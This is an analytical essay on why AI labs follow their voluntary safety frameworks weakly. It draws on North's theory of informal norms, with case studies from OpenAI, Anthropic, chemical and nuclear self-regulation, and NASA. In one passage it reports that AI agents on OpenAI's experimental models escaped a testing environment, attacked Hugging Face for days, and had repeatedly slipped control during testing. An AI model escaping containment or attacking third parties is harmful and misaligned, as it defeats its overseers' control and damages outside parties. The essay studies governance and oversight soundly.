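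OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the extra safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests had not found that autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

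Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, and said that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. On the published facts, the critics have the stronger case on timing, since OpenAI explained its reading in a document released with the model. Without the rule's precise wording and OpenAI's test results, it is harder to say whether the reading was wrong.

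The case involves both of North's problems, because the disputed ability is difficult to measure and OpenAI was interpreting its own rule. A court could settle the rule's meaning, but only if the Attorney General brought a case, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against whoever wrote it, but they might be less willing to do so when the result is a penalty. The question remained open in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models used at large scale inside the company.

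The Midas Project made a further complaint in September, which seems stronger. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document to comply with the law, its Frontier Governance Framework. It committed the company to assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each. Forlini reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the three major releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

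OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which might satisfy a promise to assess its models. That would not obviously satisfy the law, which also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

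In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

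Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and sued the company on November 16. The opening of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI had misled the public by promising strict controls while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI had not commented when Johnson (2026) reported on the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

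If a court accepts the argument about misleading the public, general consumer law could apply to some safety promises that SB 53 does not cover, including voluntary ones. This would give labs more reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A journalist or watchdog group could not have compelled that answer. But Bonta accuses the company of responding to subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Even an enforcer with coercive power depends at first on what the company hands over. It can take months for a court to make the company produce more, and several new models may appear in that time.

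### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, with different results. In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to join. They pledged to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling accidents. For the first decade they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

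The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records of toxic releases that American plants must file with the federal government. Their data covered several thousand chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Since large plants naturally release more than small ones, they compared each plant's releases, weighted by toxicity, with what would be normal for its size and line of business. They then compared members of the programme with non-members over time.

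Members tended to pollute more than comparable firms before the programme started, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The study does not prove that joining made any company worse, since companies with bad records had the most to gain from joining and may have had harder problems to fix. But it is good evidence that the public could learn little about a plant's conduct from membership alone. The association later began to require outside certification.

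Under most safety frameworks, as in the early form of Responsible Care, a company publishes commitments, assesses itself, and gains some credit for taking part. The labs' position is worse because the risks of an AI model are harder to count than chemical releases. King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because an unrelated law forced every plant, member or not, to report the same data on its releases.

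American nuclear utilities set up a stricter arrangement when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an institute team that includes engineers from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. The institute gives the grades to the utility's leaders but does not publish them. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest of the industry. Bad grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

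This meets both of North's requirements for voluntary enforcement. The inspectors can recognise poor work, and executives have a reason to act on it because they face their peers and insurers. Each utility also has a stake in the others' safety, because another serious accident could have turned the public against all of them.

Peer pressure had limits even there. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had raised concerns with the utility for years without getting a proper response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the utility's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. The institute's criticism had little effect until the regulator used its power to close the plant. American reactors became more reliable over the following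 years, but the commission also tightened its supervision, so peer inspection cannot explain all of the improvement.

The AI labs share one of the conditions that helped the utilities, since a disaster at any of them would probably bring restrictions on all, but they lack some of the others. Most utilities of that period had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by letting a colleague from another state walk around the control room. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might leave with valuable trade secrets. No American agency licenses their models or can shut one down as routinely as the commission can shut a reactor. Independent inspectors could solve the problem of trade secrets, but the labs would still have to agree to let them in.

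The nuclear arrangement also relied on keeping inspection results private, which encouraged utilities to be candid with their inspectors. California has taken nearly the opposite approach by requiring developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. If labs kept their results private as the utilities did, their leaders might get more candid assessments, but the public would have to trust an insurer or regulator to act on grades the public couldn't see.

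## Unwritten safety norms inside labs

Fines for breaking a safety framework are small and outside inspections are rare, so a lab's conduct depends heavily on what its employees expect of each other. Outsiders have trouble studying these expectations because labs don't publish details such as what happens to an engineer who delays a launch. Most of the evidence comes from former employees, anonymous sources and the companies themselves, all of whom have reasons to leave things out.

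### Three kinds of informal constraint

North divided informal constraints into extensions of formal rules, norms that other people enforce, and standards of conduct that people enforce on themselves.

North used the US Congress as one example of how informal norms extend formal rules. Committees had more influence over legislation than the written rules gave them, because members had developed customs over years of bargaining. Staff at a lab may develop similar customs when a written threshold is unclear.

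In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research, using the job of an entry-level researcher at the company as its standard. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the survey asked whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven employees chose "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered differently. Four then agreed that it was unlikely, and the fifth never gave a direct answer. Anthropic explained that the five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic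 about the model on reflection.

METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but thought the survey was poor evidence for it. "Unlikely" was the lowest answer available, so it covered everything from no chance to nearly even odds. The survey's title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, who might have felt some pressure to revise them. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, though it saw only summaries of these conversations. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it let METR publish without redactions.)

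The survey was an official procedure, but the way staff handled an inconvenient answer was informal. They seem to have treated "unlikely" as the answer that needed no checking. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a shared custom or one team's choice on one occasion. If it was a custom, it extended a rule that was written but not formal, because Anthropic's policy was voluntary.

North used the duel between Alexander Hamilton and Aaron Burr as an example of a norm that other people enforce. The night before, Hamilton wrote down his reasons for not fighting, one of which was that he would probably die. He fought anyway because he thought that refusing would damage his standing in public life. The equivalent at a lab would be a custom of delaying a launch when testers object. Norms of this sort would do the most to support a safety framework, but there seems to be no detailed public account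 of one in practice.

The evidence for a norm against complaining is slightly better. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an unnamed insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than dismissal. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Penalties of this kind enforce social norms, but two people's accounts don't show that their colleagues expect the same.

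North's third kind, personal standards, matters when somebody gives up money or another advantage for a conviction. He argued that people act on their convictions more often when they have less to lose by it, which is why judges with lifetime tenure can rule as they think right. OpenAI made acting on a conviction very expensive for departing employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company's exit agreement prohibited them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity.

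Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents suggesting that he did know, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause for future leavers, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and apologised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released former employees from their promises not to disparage the company, except where it had made the same promise in return.

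The exit agreement was a contract that OpenAI might have enforced in court, so it was a formal rule in North's sense. Informal norms depend on people being willing to criticise, and the agreement weakened them by attaching a large penalty to criticism.

### How norms interact with written rules

North's three kinds of norms describe who enforces a norm, but not whether it helps or undermines the written rules. In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, Helmke and Levitsky (2004) sorted norms by whether people generally follow and enforce the official rules, and whether the norm leads to results similar to those the rules would produce. In an earlier draft, Helmke and Levitsky (2003) asked instead whether people who follow the norm want what the rules would produce. The draft's question is easier to apply to labs, because outsiders can sometimes infer what people wanted but can rarely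 see what would have happened without the norm.

Both versions give four types. Helmke and Levitsky were writing about politics, mostly in developing countries, so the lab examples and confidence levels in this table are an extension of their work:

| | Written rules mostly work | Written rules mostly fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Compatible aims** | Complementary: asking staff to settle an unclear threshold (moderate confidence) | Substitutive: warning the public when internal channels seem inadequate (moderate confidence) |
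| **Conflicting aims** | Accommodating: reading vague terms in favour of a launch (low confidence) | Competing: keeping quiet despite a policy that invites complaints (low confidence) |

Complementary norms fill gaps in rules that people already follow. The US Senate, for example, relied on unwritten expectations of courtesy and apprenticeship that its formal procedures did not mention. Anthropic's staff survey was complementary if the company wanted an honest answer to a question it could no longer settle with tests. If the company mainly wanted permission to carry on, the survey was accommodating instead. METR's criticisms make this second reading possible, but Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up, which a company trying to hide a biased process would not normally do.

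When people dislike the results of a rule but can't change it or openly break it, they turn to accommodating norms, which keep to the rule's letter but violate its spirit. Dutch officials did something like this when they tolerated soft drugs that remained illegal. In a lab, the closest match is a habit of reading vague clauses in whatever way lets a launch go ahead. The narrow readings of Anthropic's duty to report on Claude Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's misalignment safeguards are possible examples. OpenAI argued that it had complied, so the text probably constrained it somewhat. But lawyers or executives might have chosen these readings case by case. For this to be a norm, staff would have to expect lenient readings and disapprove of a colleague who insisted on a strict one, and nobody has reported that.

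People use substitutive norms to try to achieve what the official rules were supposed to. In Mexico in the 1990s, the government and the main opposition party settled disputed elections through private agreements because the electoral courts lacked credibility. As the courts gained credibility, the parties needed fewer such deals. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former lab employees published in June 2024, fits this pattern closely. The signers asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once it existed, but wanted them to be free to go to the public until then. Going public was explicitly a substitute for the missing procedure, though thirteen people are too few to establish that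 their colleagues shared this expectation.

A competing norm makes people break one rule to follow another. Many civil servants in Ghana believed they would lose standing in their communities if they followed the hiring rules instead of finding jobs for relatives. An AI researcher may be in a similar position if company policy invites complaints but colleagues or managers treat complaining as disloyal. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. The policy should weaken a norm of silence if employees trust it, but they will ignore it if they still expect to suffer for using it.

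Confidence in the table is low mainly because a pattern of behaviour is not enough to establish a norm. Helmke and Levitsky point out that people take off their coats in a warm restaurant because they are hot, but take off their hats in church because others expect it. They ask researchers to identify what people expect, which community shares the expectation, and how that community punishes violations. Public evidence about labs sometimes indicates the first two but hardly ever documents the punishment. If a lab's staff ignore a testing rule, the lab may have a strong norm against testing, or it may just be badly organised.

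Helmke and Levitsky would not count a purely personal standard as an institution, because they require an outside penalty. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign therefore belongs in the table only if his colleagues expected it of him. North's broader definition includes such acts, but they are a weak basis for predicting what a lab will do, because the lab may lose the standard when the person who holds it leaves.

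### Norms that work against safety

North's theory does not imply that strong norms are good. Loyalty, secrecy and an expectation of shipping quickly can all make a lab work better in some ways while making safety rules harder to enforce.

Loyalty may partly explain why OpenAI's board could not uphold its dismissal of Altman. About 90% of the company's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Some may have signed out of loyalty, others because they thought the board had acted badly or because their equity was at stake. Once most of an office has signed such a letter, the rest may feel they must too.

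Secrecy is harder to judge because it helps protect model weights but can also prevent people who know about a problem from telling anyone able to fix it. The signers of the 2024 letter said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and objected only to using confidentiality to block warnings about risk.

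Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts a further dispute in July 2024 over whether OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek permission before speaking to the authorities. That October, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer asked how much of this was public relations. Even if OpenAI published the policy to repair its reputation, employees might still find it useful.

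The best-known complaint about shipping quickly came from Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. Windows Central reports that when he resigned in May 2024, he said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike had worked closely with the company's leaders, so his account deserves some weight as evidence of management's priorities. But a norm of shipping quickly would mean that ordinary employees also looked down on people who caused delays, and he could have been right about management even if employees didn't do this.

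A new chief executive or a large fine could change management's priorities fairly quickly. But if engineers think less of a colleague who delays a launch, nobody may want to be the one who reports a failure, even if a new chief executive orders more testing.

### Who speaks, and what they leave out

Former employees can describe a lab in detail without risking their jobs, but they are not a random sample of its staff. People who object to how a company handles safety are more likely to leave and to talk about it afterwards. Many also join competitors. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge of company practices and his involvement in them. Markov was willing to put the accusation before a court, but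 he had moved to Anthropic, and Musk owned another rival.

Nolan (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, for which two nonprofit watchdogs collected legal documents, press reports and insiders' stories about OpenAI's leadership and safety culture. Collections like this are useful for finding claims to check. But the groups were looking for problems, and a lawsuit, a newspaper article and an interview may all describe the same incident without drawing on three independent witnesses.

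OpenAI's exit terms biased the record in the other direction, because the people with the most to criticise may have signed away the right to do so. Former employees' silence before May 2024 is therefore almost worthless as evidence that they were satisfied. The company's later release did not fully solve this, because it excluded mutual agreements, and anyone still under the old terms might have been unable to say so. If criticism of OpenAI increased after May 2024, the company might have become worse, or criticising it might just have become less risky. Comparing the number of complaints about different labs is unreliable for the same reason.

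Eleven of the thirteen signers of the 2024 letter had worked at OpenAI or still did. Five signers were then employed at a lab, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Their anonymity fits the fear of retaliation that some signers described, but people also avoid criticising their employers for more ordinary career reasons. Nobody then working at Anthropic signed, but its employees may still have had concerns.

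Two years later, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter about slowing AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described it as a request for tools to slow AI down if necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026) described it more strongly, as urging the government to slow the pace so that safety and security could catch up. Either way, publicly expressing concern had become much more acceptable than in 2024. But the jump from 13 signatories to 1,134 exaggerates the change, because the first letter accused employers of suppressing criticism and demanded specific protections, while the second asked the government to act on the whole industry, a request that is much easier to sign while working at a lab.

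An Axios report from November 24, 2026 comes closer than either letter to showing what happens inside a lab when someone objects to a particular launch. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would put profits first, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

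The report is good evidence that a serious argument was taking place, but weaker evidence of how many people were on each side. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands who work at these companies, some of the sources were outsiders, and "many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a journalist than people who think the safeguards are adequate. Some sources may have wanted to influence the decision they were describing, which readers cannot check because the sources are anonymous.

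Some on-the-record evidence supports this. Mills notes that Anthropic's head of alignment research had written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, so an employee who expressed this worry at work would have been agreeing with a senior colleague. Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days after the report appeared, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. The pause makes it more believable that the concern had reached the top of the company, but not that employees had forced the decision, since managers may have reached the same view themselves.

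Successful objections are probably the hardest to find. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. One case was that of Timnit Gebru, whose managers at Google had approved a paper on AI ethics before executives blocked its publication and pushed her out. AIWI found that all six people tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. But these cases are public because the internal channels failed. If a tester persuades a manager over lunch to postpone a launch, there may be no document or resignation, so outsiders can't tell how often internal objections work.

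Surveys could reach employees who neither leave nor leak, but most existing assessments don't survey employees. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute sent companies a questionnaire with 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, but the answers come from the company, not its engineers. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" based on two sentences in its framework. One promises anonymous reporting without retaliation and the other protects employees who warn the government of imminent threats, but neither shows whether anyone at xAI dares to complain.

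AIWI has begun a survey, designed with Coventry University, that asks employees at six developers about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. It does not appear to have published the results. Employees choose whether to take part and may skip any question, including which company they work for. To confirm that respondents work at a lab without identifying them, AIWI plans to ask trivia that only insiders would know and look for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor completion metadata, which might put off the cautious employees it most needs to hear from.

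Helmke and Levitsky recommend asking people what they expect to happen, because questions about values can't establish that a norm exists. Nearly everyone at a lab would presumably say safety is important. A more useful survey would ask what would happen to a tester who objected the day before a launch, and whether colleagues would think better or worse of a manager who overruled the tester. If most employees at one lab gave the same answers, and those answers differed from the ones at another lab with a similar framework, that would be fairly strong evidence of a norm. The evidence also wouldn't depend on the conduct the norm is supposed to explain.

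## Whether the gap between rules and norms explains weak compliance

North's theory suggests an explanation of the labs' record that goes roughly like this:

1. Safety frameworks are formal rules.
2. Formal rules guide conduct only where norms and enforcement support them.
3. That support is weak in AI labs.
4. So labs follow their frameworks weakly.

North did not argue that a gap between rules and norms explains weak compliance at AI labs. This argument extends his work to companies he never studied. It needs revision before anyone can test it, but it is attractive because it would explain in the same way why a company neglects its own policy and why a constitution copied from another country fails.

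### Repairing the argument

Voluntary frameworks are not formal rules by North's definition, because no court or similar body enforces them. If anything, this strengthens the argument, since a written rule without an outside enforcer has less to sustain it than a statute does.

Rules also don't always need both norms and enforcement. North described formal rules that overrode existing norms. In 1974, when many new liberal Democrats had entered the US House of Representatives, a "bill of rights" for subcommittees displaced the informal arrangements under which conservative Southerners had run most committees.

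Some rules need hardly any enforcement. Hodgson points out that drivers have good reasons to stop at red lights even without the police, and that people use words as others do because they want to communicate. Rules that people gain by breaking, such as tax laws, need much more policing. A safety framework contains both sorts. A standard template for test results is convenient for everyone who has to read them, so staff will probably use it without being told to. A pause clause is more like a tax law, because a lab can gain by breaking it.

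Norms that support a rule can also develop after a lab writes the rule. Anthropic hoped its first policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as conditions for a launch, and it says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. If it is right, a clause can still work even if the norms supporting it are weak at first.

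The evidence that support in the labs is weak is clearer for enforcement than for norms. An employee who complains about a decision may be complaining to one of the people who made it, and California does not appear to have fined a lab yet. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of what lab employees expect of each other. More than a thousand of them signed a letter about slowing AI down, which shows that they are worried but doesn't show whether they would criticise a colleague for skipping a test.

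The claim that labs follow their frameworks weakly describes the record only roughly. Outsiders have documented few clear breaches of commitments still in force, and far more cases of vague promises, lenient readings and rewritten clauses. If a lab's rules had no support, it would have little reason to rewrite them, because it could ignore them without consequence. Rewriting a clause before it becomes inconvenient suggests that somebody, such as staff, customers or the press, would have objected to a breach.

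A more defensible version of the argument is therefore:

1. Voluntary frameworks are written rules without an outside enforcer.
2. If such a rule is costly to keep, it guides conduct only where people inside the lab hold each other to it, or where the company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain.
3. Neither condition holds reliably for the costliest clauses.
4. So labs tend to break those clauses, read them leniently or rewrite them, and to keep the cheaper ones.

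This version predicts differences between clauses at the same lab, and the record roughly fits that prediction. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on time and deleted its general promise to pause. But it also built its ASL-3 protections, so a lab can keep a clause that is fairly expensive to follow.

### The danger of arguing in a circle

Explaining weak compliance by weak norms requires separate evidence that the norms are weak. *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?* (Greif and Kingston 2011) illustrates the problem with the 65 mph speed limit on Massachusetts highways. Police sometimes stop drivers doing 85, but never those doing 68. A follower of North might say that drivers and police are observing an informal limit of 75, but the only evidence for that limit is the driving it is meant to explain.

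An observer makes the same mistake if they infer from a late safety report that a lab's staff don't care about reports, and then use that indifference to explain the delay. If the report had been on time, the observer could have credited a strong norm, so neither outcome would count against the explanation.

Circular reasoning can also hide the actual cause. The known cause of the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors was a misapplied setting, but someone reasoning this way could easily have blamed indifferent staff.

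Researchers could avoid circular reasoning by first surveying employees about what they expect of each other, then checking months later which required steps the labs had taken. The most informative comparison would be between two steps at the same lab that require similar resources. If skipping one would anger colleagues but skipping the other would not, and the lab performed both equally often, the norm probably made no difference.

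Anyone testing whether the gap between rules and norms explains weak compliance would also need to define "norm". Greif and Kingston complain that scholars have used "informal rules" for private ethics, for anything unwritten, and for conduct that a community punishes. These can differ. For example, a researcher may privately hate a rushed launch and still think less of a colleague who delays one.

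### The hardest case

Anthropic is known for employing people who worry about the dangers of AI, and it wrote the first safety framework. If supportive norms protected costly rules, its pause clause should have been one of the industry's commitments least likely to be dropped, but the company removed it in version 3.0 of its policy.

Supportive norms probably don't protect a rule once following it would set the company back enough. They may affect how carefully staff test a model without affecting whether the company is willing to fall behind its competitors.

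The norms at Anthropic may never have supported this rule. People can care deeply about safety without expecting their employer to stop. If most of the staff believed that a careful company should stay among the leaders, deleting the clause brought the text into line with the norm. North's theory would then fit well, but we would be inferring the norm from the behavior it is supposed to explain, like explaining why drivers go 75 by assuming an informal speed limit of 75.

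The best evidence independent of the deletion is that Anthropic had broadened the policy's exception about competitors sixteen months earlier. This is reasonable evidence of what the company's leaders thought, but much weaker evidence of what everyone else thought.

A defender of norms could also reply that norms may preserve conduct after the text has changed. GovAI's researchers noted that Anthropic kept its existing protections when it rewrote the policy. Nine months later, Anthropic paused general releases.

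Both facts are consistent with a surviving norm, but neither is strong evidence of one. Keeping existing safeguards requires a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. The pause came soon after press reports of employees' fears, so the company may have been reacting to the publicity, to its staff or to what it had learned about the models.

Better evidence would be a case in which the old clause would have required Anthropic to stop training, the new policy allowed it to continue, and it stopped anyway. Researchers would also need testimony, given before the decision, that staff expected the company to stop and would have thought badly of a manager who refused. The evidence would be stronger if stopping was very expensive and few outsiders were watching.

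If Anthropic failed to meet one of its remaining commitments, that would be another test. Williams and Freund were unsure whether the company would pause even then.

### Four rival explanations

Other theories also explain why conduct departs from written policy, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Why labs depart from their frameworks | What observers should find |
|---|---|---|
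| Decoupling | The framework is mainly for outsiders to see | Vague goals, superficial inspection, and silence about concessions |
| Structural secrecy | Each specialist sees only part of the work | Lapses that surprise even the managers, and gaps in disclosure that hide good and bad news alike |
| Institutions as equilibria | The people who must keep or enforce the rule don't gain by doing so | Conduct that changes when rewards or expectations change, whatever the text requires |
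| Honest learning | The first rules were partly mistaken | Revisions that follow new evidence, and that tighten some rules while loosening others |

More than one of these may be true, even of the same lab.

### Decoupling and structural secrecy

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt their official structure because society expects it, whether or not it helps with the work. They called this structure "formal", using the word more broadly than North does. A company without a safety programme may look negligent, so it sets one up. If the programme then gets in the way of daily business, managers separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, as when hospitals undertake to treat patients rather than cure them. They also leave the work to professionals, avoid collecting data on results,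 and turn inspection into a ceremony. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith instead of checking.

Safety frameworks fit part of this description. Twelve companies in different businesses published documents with similar components and vague wording. Anthropic's plans for AI that automates research mostly list activities instead of results, much as a hospital promises treatment rather than a cure. But a company that wanted only to appear safe would be unlikely to devote several percent of its staff to security, or to disclose that its filters had been off for eleven months.

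Anthropic's open removal of the pause clause also fits this theory poorly. Meyer and Rowan thought an organisation would lose legitimacy if it admitted that its structure didn't suit its work, so by their theory Anthropic would have kept the clause and quietly ignored it. They did mention promising reform as another partial solution, and Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap somewhat resembles such a promise.

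Anthropic did suffer some of the consequences they described. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered labs' safety commitments worthless.

Structural secrecy is a less cynical explanation, because it can develop without anyone hiding anything. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers had warned about the cold. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. According to The Field Guide, a reference site on psychological safety, Vaughan found that the division of labour kept information in separate groups, so nobody could see all of it. Decisions that look damning in hindsight seemed reasonable to each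 group at the time.

Vaughan also described how people get used to warning signs, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The shuttle's booster rockets had a recurring problem with the rubber O-rings that sealed their joints. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers kept making fixes and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, describes the same process with the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003.

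PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, adds that NASA staff minimised or explained away unwelcome results. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey may have encouraged something similar, but a single survey can't show that standards drifted over time.

The engineers who worried about the cold before the Challenger launch lacked the data to convince managers that it was unsafe. Anthropic's policy before 2026 partly guarded against this problem by putting the burden of proof on those who thought a model was safe, but such a rule helps only if the relevant facts reach the people who decide.

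Employees did not learn about the lapse involving the contractors, because the logs were off as well as the filters. Structural secrecy explains this lapse better than decoupling does, because the company got no obvious benefit from it. Structural secrecy is also a better explanation than weak norms, because employees can't criticise a lapse they don't know about.

Developers' accounts of their own revisions allow a more direct comparison. These accounts should omit weakenings about as often as strengthenings if specialisation is the problem, and more often if labs are keeping up appearances. On Zhu's strict reading, developers mentioned weakenings less often than strengthenings, and this held in seven of the eight revisions with an account. In one revision, Google DeepMind replaced its example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of 2020–2024 rates, with an unspecified acceleration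 from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu concluded that structural secrecy could explain why so many announcements were general, because people who write changelogs think in themes and lose track of individual clauses. But he thought it did not explain why developers would be quieter about weakenings, a pattern that fits decoupling better.

Labs may leave some weakenings out of their changelogs by accident. Staff usually strengthen a rule on purpose, but they can weaken one without noticing when they shorten a section. On the lenient reading, which counts vague mentions as disclosure, labs disclose weakenings almost as often as strengthenings. The figures therefore favour decoupling only slightly. They also measure what labs tell outsiders, and a lab with a misleading changelog might still follow its rules.

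Internal drafts would be better evidence. If the people who approved a revision had a list of the weakened clauses but published only the improvements, that would be decoupling. If nobody had made such a list, structural secrecy would be the better explanation.

### Rules as equilibria

North treated enforcement as something added to a rule, with its own cost. Greif and Kingston discuss an alternative in which an institution is an equilibrium, a pattern of conduct that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do. Americans drive on the right because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same. A law requiring women to drive on the right and men on the left would fail, however clearly it was written, because obeying it would make nobody safer.

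On this view, a rule holds only if each party, including those who enforce it, does best by keeping it, given what the others will do. We therefore need to know not only whether a lab has a safety officer, but also what the officer would gain or lose by stopping a launch. We also need to know whether the damage to the company's reputation from breaking the rule would outweigh the profit.

Employees face a different calculation. Suppose two testers both think a launch would break the lab's rules. If both object, managers delay the launch, which each tester values at 3. A tester who objects alone achieves nothing and suffers a loss of 2, perhaps because it costs them a promotion. Silence is worth 0. If a tester thinks the other will object with probability q, the expected value of objecting is

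3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2.

The tester will therefore object only if q is above 0.4. The same two people could both object or both stay silent, depending on whether each expects the other to object, so an outsider who saw them stay silent would be wrong to conclude that they didn't care about safety.

A written clause can help by giving both testers the same reason to object, which makes each more confident that the other will. Protecting people who object helps too. If the loss from objecting alone falls from 2 to 1, a tester will object whenever q is above 0.25.

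Greif and Kingston recount an example of this kind of coordination from the political scientist Barry Weingast's work on English politics in the 1680s. King James at first favoured the landowning Tories at the expense of the Whigs, who were too weak to remove him alone. When he began to violate the Tories' rights as well, the two groups joined forces and replaced him with William. A clear limit on what a king may do makes it easier for such groups to agree on when to act.

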